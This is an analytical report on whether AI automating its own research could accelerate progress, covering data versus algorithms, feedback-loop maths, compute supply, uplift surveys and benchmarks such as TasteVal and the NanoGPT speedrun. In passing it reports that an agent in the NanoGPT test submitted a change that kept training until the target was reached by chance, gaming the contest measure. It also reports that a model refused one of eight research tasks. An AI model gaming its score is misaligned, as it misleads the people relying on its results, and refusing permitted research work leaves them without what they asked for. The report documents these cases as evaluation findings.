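How much algorithmic progress remains possible after compute stops growing may depend heavily on the scale already reached. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes a new set of algorithms worth finding. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at 10^27 operations might have far more left to discover than one held at 10^18, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to how much. For that reason, Forethought thinks scale-dependence can be used to argue either for or against a software explosion.

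### Better data counted as better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is usually measured as whatever compute doesn't explain, so it includes improvements in training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that these improvements make up a large part of it. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's larger training set included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam questions, which are close to the skills that benchmarks measure.

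Millidge presents this as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments could not settle the question because they measured how well models predicted text from one fixed dataset.

Patel and Han ran a test much like Millidge's in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In runs of 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. These gains overlapped, as with the transformer refinements, so together they came to about 15-fold over the six years rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

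The proportions may differ at the frontier. Runs this small miss most of the benefit of scale-dependent designs, and Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making very large runs possible. Careful filtering of text may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank with scale until not filtering worked best.

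If data has driven much of past progress, the feedback loop needs AI to keep improving the data. Filtering looks easy to automate, since an AI system can train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that works best. But the gains from filtering run out, because there is a limit to how much better a selection from the same text can get. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same crawl of the web.

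### Whether AI can make its own training data

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of usable public text written by people. Epoch AI's summary of the same title gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, models would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

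That forecast assumes that training runs keep growing. In a loop with fixed training compute, each run can process only a limited amount of text, so the total supply of text is a less immediate limit. The harder problem is finding data that teaches a model something it can't already do.

Better algorithms might help by learning more from the same text. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that attributed most algorithmic progress to this, which would imply that data need not become a bottleneck. But Anson Ho, who co-wrote the analysis, wrote for Epoch AI in 2026 that the evidence was weak, because the uncertainty was very wide and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. Ho also thought the result was consistent with Millidge's view, since the effect of better text can look in the data like the effect of a better learning algorithm.

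AI can also write training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. A laboratory could use such savings to run more AI researchers on the same chips. But it has to train the larger model first, so distillation by itself reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but doesn't produce models more capable than the best existing ones.

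Models can improve further on tasks with checkable answers, because the check provides information that the model did not have. The model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which relied on this kind of training, gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

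This creates a feedback loop that needs no new human text. If a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts and its successor solves it once in 100, the successor produces 100 times as many correct solutions to learn from in the same number of attempts. The loop weakens as the model comes to solve nearly all the problems it is given, and then somebody has to supply harder ones.

So far, people have done much of that work. Millidge describes companies paying doctors and other experts to write out their reasoning, and building exact replicas of websites in which models can practise. Doing this for every human skill would be slow and expensive, and Millidge thinks the need for it suggests that models still lack some basic ability to learn. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about this kind of data than about filtering, because companies can keep producing it and AI could help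 design the tasks. Epoch AI leaves open whether better practice tasks alone could drive a software explosion.

Scale may matter here too, because a model that never succeeds has no successes to reinforce. Forethought cites evidence that small models trained this way level off at much lower performance than large ones. It considers a strong dependence on scale likely but finds no conclusive measurement of it.

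### When AI improves only part of the system

AI is unlikely to become equally good at improving code, architectures and data, so growth spurts are likely. Each spurt is limited by the share of the cost that AI can't reduce. If that share is half, the total gain stays below twofold. If it is a tenth, the gain stays below tenfold, and if it is a hundredth, below a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings.

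The spurt can end sooner if the component itself has limited room to improve. If a piece of code accounts for 40 per cent of training costs and can at most double in speed, perfecting it cuts the total by a fifth, which makes training 1.25 times as efficient. Architectures and training methods have improved by much larger factors and may have further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers out of it. Architectures are harder to improve because checking them takes more resources. An early speedup could therefore look like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration but end when the components that are easy to improve stop mattering. It could resume if a later model learned to improve whatever had become the bottleneck. Records of which components AI is improving,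 and of their share of the remaining cost, would help distinguish these cases.

### Acceleration on checkable tasks alone

Model capabilities can be uneven in the same way. Better algorithms may keep improving the narrow capabilities useful for AI research after they stop improving broad ones.

For example, suppose A doubles in 12 months, then in 9, then in 6.75. The first doubling adds 10 points to a measure of broad ability, the second 7 and the third 4.9. Algorithmic progress is accelerating, but broad ability grows at 10 points a year, then 9.3, then 8.7. To cover this case, Cunningham and colleagues add a term to their condition for how the response of broad capabilities to better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. If this term is negative enough, broad progress slows while the loop speeds up.

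They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research to software, games and much of mathematics, where a computer can check the work, while messier fields would progress slowly. This gap might not last, because a system built to do well on benchmarks could discover, for example, a way for models to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help in almost every field.

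AI research may also not be narrow enough for such a loop to keep going. An AI system can measure within hours whether a change speeds up a small training run. Finding out whether a new architecture will still be better with a million times the compute takes far more computing power, and Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that the largest gains came from inventions of that kind. In their smallest runs, the transformer was only about six times as efficient as the network it replaced. They raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. An AI researcher that relied on quick tests would discard those algorithms.

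## Whether money, chips and rival laboratories close a larger loop

A laboratory has a fixed supply of chips over a few months but can buy more over a few years. A stronger model attracts customers, whose payments help buy chips to run experiments and train the next model. AI may also help design chips and eventually build them. If these slower routes feed enough of each improvement back into research, AI progress could amplify itself even where better software alone would not be enough.

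This claim is looser than self-sustaining acceleration as defined earlier, because compute no longer stays fixed. But it still requires more than growth in compute. Chip purchases are part of the loop only if they result from an improvement in AI, so chips that investors buy because credit is cheap don't count.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the technical side into three loops and gives very rough estimates for each:

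| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | Training a model: about three months | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | All research at chip designers, chipmakers and their suppliers | Refitting factories and producing a stock of new chips: many months | 65% | a millionfold |
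| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The chance is about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and about 90 per cent for all three. These odds assume that AI has taken over all the work in question, and they don't account for regulation or conflict.

The figure for chip technology is based on the historical record, in which each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought expects a doubling of research labour alone to bring fewer, and even fewer as chips approach physical limits, but still more than one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is a return of one, so any improvement in the robots raises the return above one. Scarce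 raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the order shown in the table. Software research is entirely virtual, and laboratories can record their own staff doing it. Much of the knowledge about making chips passes from master to apprentice in companies that don't train AI models, and testing a new manufacturing process takes physical experiments. Production also needs advanced robotics, where progress has been relatively slow.

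The loops most likely to amplify themselves are therefore also the slowest. A chip loop with a gain of 1.5 and a two-year delay needs at least 3.4 years to double a lead, however fast the research, compared with 1.9 years for the software loop with a gain of 1.2 and a six-month delay. Forethought finds it plausible that software could quickly improve by a factor of about a thousand, stall, and resume progress years later once the hardware loops took effect.

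### How two fading loops can amplify together

Suppose an improvement in software leads, after one round, to a further software improvement 0.8 times as large, and an improvement in chip design leads to a further one 0.6 times as large. Separately, both effects die away. Now suppose each improvement also leads to one 0.3 times as large in the other field, because better software can do chip research and better chips can run more software research. A software improvement of size 1 then develops as follows.

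| Trips | Push in software | Push in chip design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 2.37 |

The push in software shrinks at first, as it would alone. But chip design is filling up meanwhile and begins to return more than software loses. The two settle into a fixed proportion, and from then on both grow by 1.6 per cent a trip. That growth factor, 1.016, is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix

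| | From software | From chip design |
|---|---|---|
| **To software** | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **To chip design** | 0.3 | 0.6 |

and it plays the part that G plays in a single loop. Here it equals 0.7 + √(0.1² + 0.3²).

Two loops whose individual gains are below one amplify together if the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of their shortfalls from one. Here the cross-effects multiply to 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3) and the shortfalls to 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4), so the loops amplify. With cross-effects of 0.25, the eigenvalue would be 0.97 and the push would fade. If one cross-effect were zero, the size of the other would not affect the eigenvalue, because an effect passed from one loop to the other would not return.

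*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. It models a network of research sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also finances more research in every sector, which adds an economic loop to the technological ones. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together overcome diminishing returns.

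Cunningham and colleagues restate the condition using a feedback matrix. Each entry gives the percentage change in how fast one stock accumulates when another rises by 1 per cent. The stocks are algorithmic efficiency, data, and the compute for training, experiments and inference. Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. Dividing the feedback each stock receives by that stock's own diminishing returns gives a matrix of gains like the one above. The dominant eigenvalues of the two matrices generally differ in size, but they pass 1 at the same point.

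Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this in the simulation if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

The two-loop example makes the 5 per cent less surprising. If software alone has a gain of 0.95 and chip design 0.6, cross-effects of only 0.15 each way raise the combined gain above one, because the software loop is already close to the threshold. But the 5 per cent result assumes that AI already does all software research, so the six years start from that point, not from today's partial automation. The singularity is also no more literal than in the single-loop model.

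A loop with a gain just above one can still make very little difference for a long time. If each trip around the loop amplifies an initial boost by 1.6 per cent, the boost takes 43 trips to double. If improvements take six months to affect software and two years to affect chips, those trips take about 43 years, however fast the research is. A larger loop matters within a decade only if its gain is well above one or it shortens its own delays.

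### How much the money adds

For a laboratory, the fastest of the wider loops runs through its budget. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on new compute rises in proportion to output, which can be either one company's revenue or the whole economy's GDP. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and AI labour and experiments contribute equally to research, the gain with a fixed stock of chips is 0.6.

Now let y be the percentage by which output rises when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. The extra money adds y to the gain by paying for larger training runs, and another 1.2y by paying for more experiments and more AI researchers. The larger loop passes one when

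0.6 + 2.2y > 1,

which means a y above 0.18. Data would lower the bar further, since a growing AI business also collects more of it.

For a single company, a y of 0.18 looks easy to reach. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that revenue was growing about tenfold a year at Anthropic and 3.4-fold at OpenAI. If training compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient, effective compute at the frontier was growing about 15-fold. If better models caused all the revenue growth, y would be 0.85 for Anthropic and 0.45 for OpenAI. Some of the growth surely came from customers still discovering older models, so the true values must be lower. Investors also fund much of what laboratories spend, so budgets depend on their expectations as well as on revenue.

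The figure for the economy as a whole is very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year, y would be about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of what the loop needs. The executives may be underestimating AI, but the loop would close only if they were wrong by a very large factor.

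Both figures can be right because a company can grow by taking a larger share of the world's money and chips. One laboratory's purchases barely affect the price of chips, but when all the laboratories expand at once, they bid against each other and part of the extra money goes into higher prices. The budget loop can therefore be strong for each company but much weaker for the industry.

### Laboratories that learn from each other

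The same matrix can describe laboratories instead of technologies. Burtsev puts each laboratory's own gain on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other cells. Improvements spread when researchers change employer, read a rival's papers, or use its software or models in their work. If three laboratories each have a gain of 0.7 and each gets a further 0.2 from each of the others, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1. Because this is above 1, progress amplifies itself across the group, even though each laboratory's own gain is too low for that to happen in isolation.

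Burtsev simulates three arrangements, all with invented parameters. In the table, "general" and "super" are the levels that represent artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay | Years to "general" | Years from "general" to "super" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, the leader with a gain of 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange, every laboratory below 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
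| Rival blocs with uneven exchange, each below 1 | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open group has the least research effort but the shortest second stage. The rival blocs reach the first level soonest because they put in more effort. These results mostly follow from how much transfer Burtsev assumes, and nobody has measured the real amount.

Measuring this transfer would take some care. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That lag suggests how long rivals take to catch up, but not how much of their progress comes from transfer, since they may have found the same methods themselves. Transfer also adds to the gain only if it speeds up the recipient's next discoveries. If it does, a study of a single company could correctly find a gain below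 one even though the gain across the whole industry was above one.

### How fast the supply of compute is growing

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

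The surge in 2023 is good evidence that AI progress can raise the supply of chips, because it followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pattern since then suggests that supply responds only weakly to further progress. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the best models gaining 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since late 2024, compared with 6 for models without the newer reasoning methods. If the loop through hardware were strong, chip sales should have grown faster as models improved, but their growth rate fell and then held roughly steady.

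Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which raw arithmetic speed does not measure. The number of AI agents doing research can therefore grow faster than the number of experiments they can run, so buying hardware does not necessarily remove the bottleneck on experiments.

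The leading laboratories' computing capacity has grown faster than the industry's. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from such figures that the two companies' capacity would grow about fourfold in 2026. But if the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a group of companies that starts with a quarter of it and grows fourfold a year would have all of it in a little over three years, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

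### Which limits better AI can loosen

**Money** responds fastest. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, but compute still fell short of demand and laboratories had to ration it. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) describes OpenAI dropping its video model Sora partly to free up compute, and Anthropic metering use at peak hours. An impressive model can attract more investment within months, but a disappointing one can reduce it just as quickly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was better to lose customers for a while than to go bankrupt by overestimating demand. The cloud companies are also running out of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed capital spending at five of them on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

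AI may improve **chip performance** directly, since designing chips is partly software work. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Forethought thinks the current kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold, which would take 11 or 12 years at that rate. AI-designed chips could shorten this, but factories would still have to make them.

More spending leads to more chip factories and data centres, but slowly. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand, but new chip plants take years to build. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI. Better AI could help sooner by getting more work out of existing hardware.

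**Power and local consent** are limits that better models do little to ease. Power supply, cooling and networking expand at the pace of physical construction, as Burtsev points out, and may fall behind the software long before computing reaches any fundamental limit. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years, about an eighth of the cloud companies' expected spending in 2026 alone, so cancellations have slowed the build-out but not stopped it. Faster AI progress could well increase the opposition.

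In Burtsev's model, such physical limits cap the systems a company can run but do not necessarily change the gain. One case assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the infrastructure has twice the compute AGI needs when research first reaches it. If physical capacity then grows by 28 per cent a year, the infrastructure can support superintelligence after 15.6 years, although the software could have reached it in 11.8. If capacity instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the past year, the infrastructure would be ready in about four years and the cap would cause no delay. Whether the cap delays superintelligence therefore depends on how long growth at that rate can last.

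**The size of the economy** sets the outer limit. If annual spending of $700 billion doubled every year, it would exceed world output, roughly $120 trillion, within eight years. Long before that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy. With economic growth of 3 per cent and chips still improving by 49 per cent a year, the compute that companies buy would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Better AI can raise this limit only by raising output across the economy, which takes broad capabilities, so a model that was superb at AI research and little else would barely raise it.

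## What controlled tests and surveys show about AI as a researcher

With more money and chips, a laboratory can run more AI researchers, but the loop also depends on how much more useful each new model is than the last. Most of the evidence on usefulness is about uplift, the factor by which AI raises researchers' output. The loop gain, however, depends on how fast uplift rises as models improve, rather than on its level.

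Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive, and better models don't raise that multiple. In Jones's equation, this multiplies research effort by ten once. If λ is 0.6, algorithms improve about four times as fast at first. But the next model doesn't increase effort any further, so a constant uplift adds nothing to the feedback loop's gain. Diminishing returns then slow progress just as they would with a fixed human staff.

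The table compares three hypothetical laboratories that each move to a model 10 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The slopes are differences in natural logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when small.

| Uplift with the old model | Uplift with the new model | Slope per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6.9% |

The third laboratory gets the least help from AI but has the strongest feedback. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this effect of AI capability on research labour as the first of three links in the loop. The second is the effect of extra labour on total research effort, and the third is the effect of that effort on the next model. Even if labour rises steeply with capability, the loop can still be weak if experiments are the bottleneck.

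### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that compared how long 16 experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI tools. The tools available then slowed the developers down, but the developers thought they had sped them up. On average, they overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. An error of that size could mean believing that AI had cut the time by 20% when it had added 20%.

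The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models appeared to speed developers up materially, but METR now considers the design unreliable.

Some developers refused to take part, or withheld some tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25 per cent. But if the developer withholds those five, the trial will show no saving.

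Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. Three tasks that take an hour each by hand might take two hours each with agents working in parallel. The logged time per task doubles, although the developer finishes all three in two hours instead of three. Both problems get worse as AI improves, so repeating the trial with each new model would tend to understate how fast the speedup from AI is growing, as well as its size.

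### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's ability to imagine working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked about the *value* of the work in three ways, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times.

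The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who works as before for 36 hours of the week and spends another four building a website with AI. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the whole week's output 156, so the work was done 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to the project, the week's work is worth little more than before. Value is closer to what matters for the feedback loop, though it still leaves out research that AI does on its own and any changes in how a laboratory organises its work.

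METR thinks even the value figures may be too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people answered tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

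The survey provides a rough estimate of the slope. Asked in the same wording about each year, the median respondent put the uplift in value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. The best models gain about 14 ECI points a year, so the first increase is about 3 per cent per point. The second would be only 1.6 per cent per point at the same rate of progress, so respondents expected the uplift to keep rising but the slope to fall.

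If everyone's answers are 50 per cent too high in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct, but a bias that changes between the years would distort it. The uplift that respondents remembered for March 2025 is close to what the developers in the trial thought they had gained at about that time, when AI was actually slowing them down. If people have since become better at estimating their uplift, true uplift has risen faster than reported uplift.

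Self-reports from Anthropic are higher, but they are harder to compare over time. METR says its own figure of 2 for March 2026 is consistent with a survey of fewer than 20 people in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported roughly fourfold uplift, based on a poll of 130 people on the company's messaging system. A rise from twofold to fourfold within a few months would be very steep, but the samples were different and the first was tiny. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

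METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. It found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence. It also suspects that Anthropic's staff estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have done without it, as in the website example. It recommends asking about value, and asking managers or people who study productivity as well as the researchers.

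### Testing the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Each of its eight tasks sets a fixed problem in AI research, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports what happened. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

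Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the benchmark. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven tasks it did not refuse. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

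The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Part of this change could reflect faster general progress, so it is more useful to compare the multiplier with ECI. Before the change, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points, a slope of 4.4 per cent per point. Since then it has doubled every 4.6 points, a slope of about 15 per cent per point, with an interval of roughly 8 to 22 per cent. The slope has more than tripled, which is stronger evidence for the loop than a model overtaking the experts.

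This slope applies only to AI-directed experiments. If these experiments account for half of all research effort, a 15 per cent rise in their productivity raises overall research productivity by about 7.5 per cent.

The models' final scores rose less dramatically than the compute multiplier. Relative to the expert's, they doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The two measures can diverge because scores usually rise slowly towards the end of a run. If an expert reaches 98 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model might reach 100 in half the time and still finish at only 102. The compute multiplier matters most if a laboratory wants a known result with fewer chip-hours, but final scores are the better guide if progress depends on getting well beyond what experts achieve.

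TasteVal also offers evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments, a central question in the debate about fixed compute. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best predictions closed about half the gap between guessing that the score would match the previous one and the estimated limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of that gap by October 2030. In a separate test, forcing Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while experiments ran was estimated to make it 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no effect.

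Some weaknesses remain even on these well-defined tasks. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

### When agents run out of easy improvements

TasteVal starts from weak solutions with plenty of room for improvement, whereas laboratories mostly work on systems that skilled people have already optimised. To test agents on a more heavily optimised system, METR (2026) used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

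METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value for money below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR estimated that human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model. An agent that finds a 1.2 per cent improvement for $3,000 and then stops would have a horizon of $3,000.

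METR started each agent from a speedrun record set in March 2026 and gave it up to $10,000 for computing and model use. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived re-testing. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and made training about 1.5 per cent faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of that gain. One rejected change kept training until the model happened to reach the target, which saves time in the contest but is no use elsewhere. For comparison, METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the speedrun.

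The $3,300 horizon for Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the estimate that a 1 per cent improvement costs $2,500 of human labour. If it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The 1.5 per cent speed-up is the same in every case, so it is a safer summary of what the agent added.

The human data show surprisingly little sign of diminishing returns. The labour needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed roughly constant as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which would put β close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its figures for human effort are very uncertain.

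Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple-picking model of AI R&D* (2026) suggests why agents start well and then stall. It compares improvements to apples at different heights on a tree, where an agent can reach only the lower ones. Suppose there are 100 apples, each worth a 1 per cent improvement. A person can pick any of them for $2,500 each, while an agent can pick only the lowest 20, for $100 each. The agent picks those 20 for $2,000, compared with $50,000 for a person. Spending more on the agent after that achieves nothing, and adding a second copy doesn't help because it can reach only the same 20.

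If the next model can reach 30 apples, it adds ten to the 20 already picked. A laboratory with a fixed model therefore gets a one-off gain, however little the picking costs, and the loop depends on how much higher each new model can reach. The apple-picking model also predicts that work by earlier agents will leave less for later ones, whereas earlier human work will not change how agents compare with people. The NanoGPT code that METR started from already contained some AI-generated improvements, so the agents' results may understate what they could do on code that only people had optimised.

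Newer models seem to perform better. METR's test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. In a related contest limited to the optimiser, Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record, compared with 39 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Fable 5 ran for longer, but after 24 hours it had already passed the result that Opus 4.8 took three days to reach. Matching a record that people have already set is probably easier than beating it, especially if a model has seen their solutions in training.

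TasteVal supports the same conclusion. After 30 hours of computing, 21 per cent of GPT-5's attempts were still improving, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's.

Neither test establishes whether AI can make the hardest discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. But none of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Human work on NanoGPT did produce inventions, including the Muon optimiser, which METR (2026) classes as a breakthrough and which later models such as Kimi K2 adopted. Original improvements of all kinds took roughly eight times as much effort for each 1 per cent gain as borrowed ones.

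### Research with no clear score

Both TasteVal and NanoGPT give a model a number to improve. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and provide little evidence about generating research ideas or choosing between them. A researcher choosing a problem may not learn for months whether the choice was good.

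Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difficulty by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. The multiplier roughly halved for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, so the newer model remained eight to ten times as efficient as the older one. On this limited evidence, hiding the scoring method lowers research skill but does not slow its improvement from one model to the next. However, with only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the models were still given the problem to solve.

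AI models do worse on tests that rely more on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests to more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

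Anthropic built a test of judgement in which a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would score 77 per cent. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Carrying out both proposals would be a better test, but it would take far more resources.

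A result of zero useful designs shows roughly how capable models are now, but almost nothing about how fast they are improving. Several generations of models could each get closer to a useful design and still score zero, and then the next might pass. Scoring designs on a scale, or recording how much human editing each one needed, would reveal progress earlier.

### Measuring the slope

Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of the effect of extra AI capability, rather than of having AI at all. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same compute, and compare the value of their results. Every team would have AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part or hold back their best tasks. Each team could also run as many agents as it liked, because the trial would measure the team's results over the whole period rather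 than the time spent on each task.

The models' ECI scores would have to be far enough apart to produce a detectable difference in research output. If the true slope is 5 per cent per ECI point, ordinary variation between teams would hide the effect of a one-point difference, but a five-point difference would raise output by 28 per cent. Repeating the trial with later pairs of models would show whether the slope was rising, as it has on TasteVal, or falling, as METR's survey respondents expected.

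Such a trial would cover everything the teams do, including choosing problems, but only a company with strong unreleased models could run it on frontier research. The results would also take time to judge. If it takes six months to tell whether a project was worthwhile, and TasteVal's recent trend continues, the best models by then would be four times as efficient at choosing experiments as the ones in the trial.

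## What observation inside AI companies shows

Only an AI company could run such a trial, but an outsider can study the records a company already keeps. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with access to internal data that it called unprecedented. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

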